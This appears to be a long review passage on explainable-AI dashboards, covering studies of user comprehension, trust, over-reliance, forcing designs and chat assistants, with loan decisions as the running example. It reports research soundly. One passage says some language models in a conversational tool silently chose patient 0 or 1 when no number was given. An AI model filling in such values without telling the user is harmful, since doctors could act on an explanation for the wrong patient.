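Self-ratings are good evidence of how people feel about a dashboard, which affects whether they will open it again, but much weaker evidence of understanding. Baer and colleagues found that people who felt they understood made more accurate predictions than the rest only when the explanations were fully correct. Dashboard users rarely know how correct an explanation is, so they can't tell when their sense of understanding is reliable.

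Small samples can show that a problem exists. If one trained data scientist in a study of eleven accepts an absurd spike in a chart, designers know this can happen and can try to prevent it. But small samples give only a rough idea of how common a problem is. Of 20 DashAI users, 16 succeeded (80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 92%). Of 70 people, 42 found the worst-treated group (60%, with an interval from 48% to 71%). The true correlation between felt and tested understanding, estimated at 0.26, could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.5.

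Comparisons between small groups need even more care. In the FairAware study, the improvement in test scores was statistically significant among the 35 job seekers but not among the 35 HR employees. The two groups' improvements didn't differ significantly, so this doesn't show that job seekers learned more. Scores from different studies aren't comparable either, because there is no standard test. A score of 43% on one questionnaire may represent better understanding than 60% on an easier one.

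Almost all of these studies observed people only once, using the tool for about an hour at most. This is realistic for an applicant, who may see an explanation of a refusal only once, but less so for a loan officer, who might use the same dashboard every day for a year. The officer could learn what the measures mean, as some FairAware participants seemed to do when their early confusion faded, or could get used to the colours and stop reading the numbers. To find out which happens, researchers would have to test the same officers again after months of use, on cases where the dashboard's usual pattern no longer holds.

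## Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that combines belief in a system's accuracy with willingness to depend on it, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its recommendations. Researchers usually measure trust with ratings and reliance by counting decisions. A loan officer who distrusts the model behind a dashboard may still accept its scores because the bank demands a written reason for every override, and one who trusts the model may override it for a customer they know well.

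*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Someone who accepts everything an accurate model recommends will get good results, but this isn't appropriate reliance because they also accept the model's mistakes.

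### An officer who looks discerning

Suppose the bank gives an officer 100 test cases with known answers. The model recommends the right decision in 80 of them.

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Model is wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The officer accepts 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so over-reliance is 75%. They reject 5 of the 80 right ones, so under-reliance is about 6%. They still look discerning, because they accept a larger share of the right recommendations (94%) than of the wrong ones, and half of their ten overrides are justified, whereas only one in five would be if they had picked cases at random.

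The officer also doesn't improve on the model's accuracy. When the only choices are to approve or refuse, rejecting a recommendation either corrects an error or creates one. The officer corrects five of the model's errors and makes five new ones, so 80 of the 100 final decisions are right, the same number the model would have got right alone.

The officer might have made some of the 15 accepted errors without the model. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure of over-reliance. People decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, and only a change from a correct decision to follow wrong advice counts as over-reliance. Suppose the officer first decided correctly in 10 of the 20 cases where the model was wrong, then kept 5 of those decisions and changed the other 5. Over-reliance is then 5 out of 10, or 50%. In the remaining 10 cases the officer had already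 made the same mistake as the model, so nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

Averages can also hide when people rely too much on AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. Wrong advice misled them in only 1.7% of cases where they had started with the right answer, and they missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from right advice. But when several AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

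### Should a good display raise trust?

Designers often count higher trust as a success. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, but this count doesn't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites an argument that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. If so, a display of a bad model should lower users' trust in it.

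Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested this with a model they knew to be biased. It recommended loans on the basis of age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and on a test set it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. They ran eleven online surveys with 818 participants in total, mostly people with little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw seven decisions with explanations. One of the seven showed a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and only one of them got the loan.

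Six of the surveys, with 438 participants, compared six types of chart from five tools. Three of these, the LIME bar chart and the two SHAP plots, were described earlier. ELI5 lists each feature's contribution in a coloured table. Ceteris-paribus profiles use a separate chart for each feature to show how the applicant's score would change if only that feature changed. Anchors gives a rule, such as a combination of occupation and hours, that is enough to keep the model's decision the same. Kaufman and colleagues standardised the order and size of the features' contributions so that differences between the surveys would come from the chart design.

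To measure comprehension, the study had participants answer questions about what the model would decide, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards approval or refusal. To measure trust, it had them rate statements such as "This model is accurate" and say how far they would trust the model to decide on a loan for themselves and for others. Participants also said whether they thought the model was fair and whether it used features it shouldn't.

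| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). Perceived bias seems to explain why, since the ranking of the six charts by trust was the exact reverse of their ranking by perceived bias.

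Kaufman and colleagues examined this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each of those went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.63 points of trust per point of comprehension. With perceived bias accounted for, the link between comprehension and trust was close to zero (0.05) and not statistically significant. So participants who understood the model better trusted it less because they saw more bias in it, not because understanding a model in itself lowers trust.

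The comprehension test put the two lowest-scoring charts at a slight disadvantage. Its questions were about the size and direction of each feature's contribution, which LIME, SHAP and ELI5 show directly and the other two don't.

### Three experiments on what causes trust

A mediation analysis can't establish causes, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments, each comparing two surveys that differed in one respect. They report each result as a standardised difference, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

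| What they changed | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added explicit values to the ceteris-paribus chart | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replaced the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Used a busier chart for the same biased model | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, participants could move the mouse over a chart to see how much each feature had contributed. They understood the biased model better, saw more bias in it and trusted it less. (One of the two groups came from the earlier surveys, so differences between the groups of recruits may have affected the result.)

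For the second experiment, Kaufman and colleagues trained another model to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. Its accuracy was 79.0%, compared with 81.4% for the biased one. They showed both models in a chart that combined the clearest elements of the existing tools. Participants rightly trusted the fairer model more.

In the third experiment, both groups saw the biased model in versions of the combined chart. One version showed extra ceteris-paribus charts when the mouse moved over a feature, and the other was as simple as possible, with no axes. People who saw the busier version perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although the model was just as biased and they understood it almost equally well. The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the busier chart would trust the model more roughly 56% of the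 time.

A bank could exploit this without lying. Charts of how a score would change are useful, and a designer might add them in good faith. Testing users' comprehension wouldn't reveal the problem, since comprehension hardly changed. A better check is to show people the same display with a biased model and with a fair one, as in the second experiment, and see whether they trust the biased model less.

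People's own interests seem to affect their trust more than the design does. Participants trusted the model far more when they expected it to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them (a difference of 1.26). This is a correlation, and people who already trust a model may also expect it to treat them well. But it suggests that approved applicants will rarely complain about bias, even when the chart is clear.

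The study has two important limits. First, Kaufman and colleagues asked participants about their trust but didn't observe whether they accepted or rejected recommendations, so the study doesn't show whether reliance changed. Second, sex was one of the features on the chart, which made the bias unusually easy to suspect. Some participants thought the fairer model was discriminatory because it listed sex and age. With the earlier model, which penalises career breaks but never uses gender, someone could understand all six charts perfectly and still trust it.

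### Readable models and missed errors

Several older experiments measured reliance directly. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people, over four experiments, to estimate flat prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, and only some participants could see inside it. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features and either visible or hidden weights, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same New York City flats, and the models' rounded predictions were the same for all the typical ones.

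People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. They also said they were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who used an eight-feature model whose weights were hidden, by 0.25 on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow the predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence didn't appear again when 750 other people did the same task with lower prices.

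The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced the flat far too high. Anyone who could see the weights had the information needed to spot this. Yet people with visible weights corrected the price less than people with hidden weights, and the result was the same in the second experiment.

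Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd flat. In their fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a message in red saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those people corrected the price more, and visible weights no longer made a significant difference. The third experiment is consistent with this, since visible weights did no harm when its 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

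These experiments used one simple model, and the participants were members of the public with little at stake. They don't show that hiding a model's workings is good policy. The researchers used the visible weights to work out which flats the model would get wrong, and an auditor can use a readable model to find errors in the same way. An officer dealing with one application may find a warning that it is unusual more useful than the full set of weights.

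### Explanations that make all advice more convincing

Early studies often found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was more accurate on its own than people were, with or without its help. In one study on fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. In such a setting, anything that leads people to agree with the AI more often raises their accuracy, even if they never learn to spot its mistakes.

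Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw its recommendation with a confidence score, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases, mostly chosen by LIME. For logic questions, it was a short written argument prepared by one of the researchers.

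People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. When they also saw an explanation, they were 88% accurate, which was not significantly different. Explanations didn't significantly improve on the confidence score in the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them.

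Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but the averages hid this. When an AI is right in 84% of cases, a gain of one percentage point on those cases cancels out a loss of about five points on the rest. A bank that looked only at overall accuracy could therefore conclude that an explanation was harmless even though its officers were missing many more of the model's errors.

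The book reviews were an exception, as highlighting the reasons for the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that noticing them taught people to rely on the AI less. The researchers also added an argument for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people agree with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate.

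More recent work has found the same pattern with explanations written by language models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance mainly when the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy didn't improve. This came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would provide. Similarly, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people did worse when ChatGPT explained a wrong answer.

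### Making people think first

If people don't examine explanations on their own, a designer can try to make them do so. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into explaining the system and encouraging people to consider the evidence for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, combined the two. They borrowed the cognitive forcing function from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause interrupts a doctor's quick judgement.

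Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended a replacement and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, the recommendation and its explanation appeared immediately, in one case with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs made people choose an answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. The results for finding the right ingredient were:

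| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but they still followed almost half of the wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people without any AI did much better than people who had its advice, whether or not they were forced to think. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking people for an initial answer over making them pause.

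The forcing designs hardly changed the overall score. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 percentage points on those should have raised the overall score by nearly five points. It rose by only one, which suggests that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. A bank would have to decide which mistakes cost more before adopting such a design.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong advice about ingredients, but not significantly more of its right advice. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, so a company that chose its dashboard by user ratings might reject the version that prevented the most errors. The designs worked best for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy it less also became better at finding the right ingredient to replace, but not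 significantly better at also choosing its replacement.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It combines their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. On the same kind of standardised scale as above, people with AI help scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference.

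People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (effect size 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (−0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, accuracy on fake hotel reviews was 55% for people, 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. On pictures of birds, it was 81% for people, 73% for the AI and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI.

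In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) combined results from 27 articles with 7,706 participants to compare people who saw AI advice with an explanation to people who saw only the advice. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which is less than one percentage point if the standard deviation of people's accuracy is ten points. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the weakest methods, but only 0.05 in those with the soundest, which was not statistically significant. The gain did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples.

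The two meta-analyses agree that explanations add little on average, although they address different questions and probably include some of the same experiments. The review of medical imaging looks more favourable, since 23 of its 34 studies reported better diagnoses. But most of those studies compared doctors before and after they received help, or used similar measures, so the improvement may come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation. Haag found that explained advice improved performance by 0.52 compared with no help at all, but that figure also includes any effect of the advice itself.

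### When checking is cheaper than solving

Explanations can help a lot in some cases even when their average effect is near zero. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts worked with an AI on real tasks from their jobs. Some also saw heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the AI's prediction. In a manufacturing task, the heatmaps cut the median error rate to a fifth of the rate with unexplained advice.

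One reply to the disappointing averages is that explanations help when checking them takes less effort than solving the problem. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, cites a study that weighed effort against benefit in this way and found situations in which explanations reduced over-reliance. On this view, people who accept advice without checking it aren't necessarily careless, because checking may take more effort than it saves.

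Suppose the loan model is wrong in 20% of cases and each mistake later takes up 30 minutes of the officer's time. Accepting every recommendation then takes an average of 6 minutes per case, and reviewing every application in full takes 20 minutes, so accepting is the rational choice. Now suppose the explanation shows that the model refused an applicant because of a past default, and the officer can check the file for that default in one minute. Even if this catches only half of the errors, the average time falls to 4 minutes per case (1 for the check and 3 for the remaining mistakes). An explanation that reads "length of employment: −0.12" doesn't save time in this way, because the officer can't quickly check whether −0.12 is right.

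This fits several of the results. A heatmap shows an inspector where to look. Highlighted words in a beer review save little effort, since the reader must still read the whole review to check whether the highlights left anything out. The red warning about bathrooms made the model's error easy to check, and people corrected it more. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task.

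Even when an AI's advice is easy to check, people may not check it. Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary design listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and when the AI was wrong, the most important ingredient was missing from the list. People could have compared the list with the picture in seconds, but they still followed 64% of the wrong advice.

### Learning from outcomes

People may also need to find out when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only 10 of the 74 papers included groups that were told the right answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by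 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution, because participants who learned the right answer after every case outperformed the AI but did just as well with a confidence score as with an explanation.

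Loan officers seldom learn how their cases turn out. A bank could let them practise on past applications with the model's explanations and reveal the outcome after each decision, but only for loans it had approved.

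## Interactive controls and chat assistants

Most dashboards have controls that let users, such as a loan officer practising on past applications, choose which cases they see, change an applicant's details and run the model again. Some newer ones also accept typed questions. Designers hope that people who can test their own ideas about a model will understand it better than people who only look at charts.

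### What each control does

Google's What-If Tool has most of the usual controls. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts: an editor for single cases, a tab of performance and fairness figures, and a tab showing how each feature's values are distributed. In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) present a research prototype of the same name for models that give each feature its own curve, such as the Explainable Boosting Machine. Before designing it, they asked nine machine learning researchers and practitioners what questions people should be able to ask a model, and turned the answers into a list of six capabilities, with house prices as the running example.

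Filters limit the charts to a subgroup. When the bank's analyst filters for applicants with less than a year in their job, the displayed error rate rises from 9% to 25%. Filters make it easy to find groups with high error rates, including some that are high only by chance. If a model's true error rate is 9% in every group, about one in 30 groups of 50 people will still show an error rate of 18% or more. An analyst who tries 60 filter combinations should expect to find about two such groups, and should check them on fresh cases before reporting a problem.

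Linked views apply one selection to several charts. Gamut has three views: the curves for all the features, an explanation of individual predictions, and a table of the data. When a user selects a house, all three show it. The user can read how much the house's age added to its predicted price and see where that age falls on the model's curve, which connects the local explanation to the global one. Linked views also help with a question Hohman and colleagues list, which is whether to believe a model that values a new house at $400,000 when it learned mostly from older homes priced between $100,000 and $300,000. If the table has hardly any similar houses, the user can see that the model had little relevant data, which the price alone would not show.

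Users can answer "what if" questions by editing an input and rerunning the model. In the What-If Tool, the user picks a case from a scatter plot, types a new value for a feature and gets a new prediction. One edit reveals more about some models than others. Gamut's models add up a separate curve for each feature, so if the curve for bedrooms is at $20,000 for three and $32,000 for four, a fourth bedroom adds $12,000 to the predicted price of any three-bedroom house. The What-If Tool also works with models that combine features in more complicated ways. In those models, an extra $10,000 of income might raise one applicant's score by 0.08 and leave another's unchanged. Changing one feature at a time can also miss a solution. The applicant in an earlier example could pass with a higher income and fewer credit cards together, but neither change would have been enough alone.

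The What-If Tool can also find the nearest case with the opposite outcome. Hohman and colleagues describe a similar search, in which a model recommends buying a house and the user asks for the most similar real house that it advises against. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant with an income of $31,000 and three credit cards, and the nearest approved applicant has $33,000 and two cards but is otherwise the same. The analyst can then edit the refused application one value at a time. If the model still refuses at $33,000 with three cards but approves at $31,000 with two, the number of cards explains the different outcomes.

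Unlike a counterfactual that a program constructs, the nearest case is a real person's record, so it can't describe a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. But in a small data set, the nearest case may differ from the applicant's in many features. It also belongs to another customer, so a bank can show it to its own analyst but not to the applicant.

### Moving a threshold

Some dashboards have a slider for the decision threshold. Suppose the bank lowers its threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 and looks at the 1,000 past applicants from the earlier error table. Of these, 700 of the 800 who had been in their jobs for a year or more repaid, as did 140 of the 200 who were newer to their jobs.

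| Threshold | Time in the job | Approved | Refused, but repaid | Approved, but defaulted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | A year or more | 690 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 0.60 | Less than a year | 120 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| 0.50 | A year or more | 720 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.50 | Less than a year | 155 | 15 | 30 | 45 |

The lower threshold looks fairer. The approval rate for people new to their jobs rises from 60% to about 78%, while the rate for everyone else rises only from 86% to 90%. The impact ratio between the groups rises from 0.70 to 0.86, above the common warning level of 0.8. The model also looks slightly more accurate, with 85 errors instead of 90.

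But the number of loans to people who default doubles from 30 to 60. If each default costs the bank $5,000 and each good customer it turns away costs $1,000 in lost profit, the cost of its mistakes rises from $210,000 to $325,000. The slider makes these effects visible in seconds, but the bank still has to decide which of them matters most. (FairAware's weight sliders leave users with a similar choice.)

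### Why interaction might help

To edit an input, people need some idea of what to change. An officer might think that $10,000 more would get an applicant approved, enter the figure and find that it doesn't. The surprise should make the officer look for another reason. Reading a finished chart doesn't require a guess, so a reader can agree with it without discovering that they have misunderstood the model. Kaur and colleagues connect this argument to Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, automatic thinking and slower, deliberate thinking. They expected interactive tools to encourage the slower kind.

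Interactive controls may not help people understand a model. People can move a slider without first predicting the result, or try only the changes they already expect to work. They also have to learn the controls, which leaves less effort for understanding the model. People who clicked more in FairAware understood it no better, so counting clicks is not enough to tell whether the controls help.

### An admissions model that people could edit

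An early experiment favoured interaction. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, asked 199 people to work out how a model decided graduate school admissions. The model gave each applicant one of four results, from strong reject to strong accept, based on a weighted sum of 15 attributes such as test scores. The applicants were invented, but their data matched published statistics for applicants to a real university.

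Cheng and colleagues made four versions of the display, each either interactive or static and either "white-box" or "black-box". Interactive versions let people change a student's attributes and see the resulting decision, while static ones offered a fixed set of students to browse. White-box versions had a bar that showed how the weighted attributes added up and where the boundaries between decisions lay, while black-box versions showed only the attributes and the decision. Participants then took a quiz that included predicting decisions and working out how a change to an application would alter the decision.

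People who used the interactive versions did better on the quiz and felt they understood the model better. The white-box bar improved quiz results but not people's sense of understanding. The interactive versions took more time to use. Neither the type of display nor how well people understood the model affected their trust in it.

People who could edit the applications may have learned more because the controls made them think, or simply because they spent longer on the task. The model was also well suited to learning by trial and error. In a weighted sum, a given increase in test score adds the same amount for every student, so people can learn a rule that applies to everyone from a few edits.

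The designers had also kept the display simple. They developed it in workshops with students and others. When one participant couldn't tell whether the tool had registered a change, they added a loading animation and made the decision refresh after every edit. General-purpose dashboards have many more controls and must work for models their designers have never seen.

### Practitioners who did better without a tool

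Kaur and colleagues tested such dashboards on 119 machine learning practitioners with more than three years' experience on average. The test used the 1994 census records from an earlier study of data scientists, with the same false spike at age 38. Participants had to answer five multiple-choice questions about the data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000.

The researchers divided the participants among five set-ups. One group got a model and a programming notebook with no ready-made explanations. Two groups got static charts, either from a glass-box model or from SHAP. The last two got interactive tools that used the same kinds of explanation: Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard for the glass-box model and the What-If Tool with SHAP. The averages were:

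| | Minutes on the questions | Effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| Static glass-box charts | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| Static SHAP charts | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

People with static charts spent about a fifth as long on the questions as people without a tool, and scored 15 to 17 percentage points lower. (The paper's summary gives this as 17% less accurate.) People with interactive tools finished as quickly as those with static charts and scored no better, but they found the work harder and needed more than twice as many hints.

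Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two of them as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40% on average. All four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%, so even experienced practitioners with a full dashboard did hardly better than chance.

The group without a tool still had access to some explanations. Its notebook included code for ranking the features, and its hints pointed to software for explaining single predictions. For one question, the hint contained the same chart that the other groups saw straight away. So the experiment mainly compared people who had to fetch or build their explanations with people who received them ready-made. The group without a tool read more documentation and wrote more code. Some of its extra 15 minutes must have gone on programming rather than thinking about the model, but its members still learned more.

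### Satisficing

Kaur and colleagues explain the results by satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough instead of comparing all of them. For example, someone ordering a meal through an app may pick the best-rated dish without reading the whole menu. This is usually sensible because comparing everything takes more time than it is worth, but it leads to poor choices when the shortcut is unreliable.

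One question shows how this could happen with a chart. Participants saw how much each feature contributed to one person's prediction and had to say what the model predicted and why. The right answer was an income above $50,000, because the positive contributions together outweighed the negative ones, but participants had to add up the bars to see this. A large negative bar for the model's starting value made a low income look like the obvious answer. Another tempting option was that the person had never married, which fits a common belief about who earns well.

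On this account, people with static charts satisfice because the charts seem easy. Several said the charts matched their common sense, which gave them no reason to look further. People with interactive tools gave up and fell back on quick rules because the tools wore them out, which Kaur and colleagues call "surviving". One What-If Tool user complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles going on". The group without a tool was in between, with work that required attention but didn't overwhelm anyone.

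The comments support this explanation better than the answers do. Kaur and colleagues point out that people with tools often chose plausible answers, but three of the five options were plausible by design. Random guessing would have produced a plausible answer 60% of the time, and people with tools gave one in 280 of 470 cases, also 60%, so the answers don't show whether people settled for something reasonable-looking or barely tried. Everyone received a $25 gift card for finishing, whatever their score, and Kaur and colleagues accept that a large enough reward for accuracy might have changed the outcome. A data scientist whose own bank will use the model has more reason to be careful than the participants did.

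People who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to satisfice by picking the answer that merely looked right on the chart. Across all 119 participants, those who were less confident and more suspicious of the data tended to score higher, perhaps partly because the group without a tool was both more cautious and more accurate. People who rated their set-up as easier to use put in less effort, so a company that picks the dashboard with the best usability ratings may get the one that people examine least.

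### A guided sequence of charts

Baniecki and colleagues found evidence of the opposite when they tested interactive explanatory model analysis, the approach behind the modelStudio dashboard. In this approach, each chart should answer a question raised by the last. The participants were 30 data science practitioners, from students to researchers, who audited a random forest that predicted which COVID-19 patients would develop acute kidney injury. They had to decide whether the model's prediction was right for each of 12 patients, and it was wrong for half of them.

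Participants answered the same question three times for every patient, with more charts each time. They first saw one chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. Then they also saw how the prediction would change if the most important feature had a different value. The last screen added Shapley values and a similar what-if chart for another feature. Participants could view charts of the model's overall behaviour throughout.

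| | First screen | Third screen |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the prediction | 52% | 66% |
| Gave a definite answer | 23% | 35% |
| Answered "I don't know" | 13% | 5% |

The improvement is large, but it isn't clear that the charts caused all of it. Everyone saw the screens in the same order, so people may have improved partly because they thought about each patient three times. Baniecki and colleagues also chose the patients whose charts three experts most agreed on. This made the questions fair, but it left out patients whose charts were harder to interpret. For two of the 12 patients, accuracy fell at one of the steps. When asked about drawbacks, 15 of the 21 people who answered said that so many explanations could overload the reader.

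Participants in this study saw the screens in a fixed order so that the researchers could measure each step. Nobody operated a dashboard, and the researchers say that open dashboards still need to be tested with people. The result therefore supports showing several charts in a sensible order, but it is not evidence for giving people controls.

The guided format of Baniecki and colleagues' study may explain much of the difference between its results and those of Kaur and colleagues. Users of the What-If Tool had to decide which chart to open and what to change, and could stop as soon as an answer seemed good enough. Participants in the guided study made none of these decisions and had to reconsider their answer after every new chart. The studies also made different comparisons, as Baniecki and colleagues compared several explanations with one, while Kaur and colleagues compared ready-made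 explanations with ones users had to find.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern too. Their interactive display offered one obvious thing to do, and people spent longer with it than with the static version. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, the interactive tools had dozens of things to do, and people left within five minutes. Interaction seems to help when it gets people to spend time on the model rather than the tool. A bank could replace a page of controls with a short exercise in which the officer predicts the effect of a change, makes the change and checks the prediction.

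### Asking in words

With a chat assistant, users don't have to find the right chart. TalkToModel, a 2023 system, popularised the idea. Users could type a question about a model's prediction in ordinary language and get an answer based on standard explanation methods. The system used a language model trained to translate each question into a command. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla report in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) that its best version translated only 76.8% of questions correctly.

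Barbu and colleagues' own system, the Explainability Assistant, uses a general-purpose language model instead. Suppose a doctor asks which features contributed most to the prediction for patient 42. The language model picks a function from a list of twenty, such as "feature importance for one patient", and fills in the number 42. An ordinary program then runs that function on the medical model and displays the result in a fixed format. The program doesn't send the result to the language model, so the language model can't misquote the figures, and the patient's stored data don't go to the company that runs the language model.

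A chat assistant can run the wrong function. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 requests, and the best chose the right function with the right details 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which they used with real participants, did so 87% of the time, but it responded correctly in only 2 of 15 cases where a request conflicted with something earlier in the conversation. Two of the other models made a more dangerous error: if the user forgot to give a patient number, they sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without notifying the user. The doctor would then read an accurate explanation for the wrong patient. A dashboard normally keeps the patient's number on the screen.

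Barbu and colleagues then compared the assistant with ExplainerDashboard, the free tool with seven tabs described earlier. Both used the same methods to explain the same small decision tree for heart disease. Ten people with healthcare backgrounds took part, but the researchers discarded five sets of answers that showed signs of AI help or of taking part only for the money. The remaining five can reveal problems but are too few to show how common those problems are.

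The clearest difference came from a question about which feature had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction. Four of the five participants answered correctly with the assistant, but with the dashboard all five gave the feature that mattered most to the model overall. The dashboard showed local and global importance next to each other, and two participants wrote that they weren't sure which the question meant. The assistant avoided this confusion because its answers were about the patient the user had named.

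The assistant caused a different confusion. When asked which model made the predictions, one participant answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite", which was the language model running the conversation, instead of the decision tree that assessed the patients. Someone who makes this mistake might trust the diagnosis because the conversation goes well, although the tree was wrong about one test patient in five.

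Participants found the assistant easier to use and its explanations clearer, typically by two points on a five-point scale, but they didn't trust it more than the dashboard. All three interviewees wanted a combination of the two. One thought a dashboard was more suitable for professional work because it shows the user's expertise, a reason unrelated to how well it explains the model.

### Chat and over-reliance

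*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how chat affects decisions in a larger experiment. In it, 306 people judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They decided once by themselves, then saw the AI's advice and could change their minds. The AI was right in 70% of cases.

One group saw only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a what-if page. Two more groups got the same explanations through a chat in which they chose questions from buttons and menus. In one of these two groups, the chat also steered people back to the features they had named as their own reasons. The last group could type anything to an assistant based on GPT-4, a language model now several generations old.

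| | Advice only | Dashboard | Button chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
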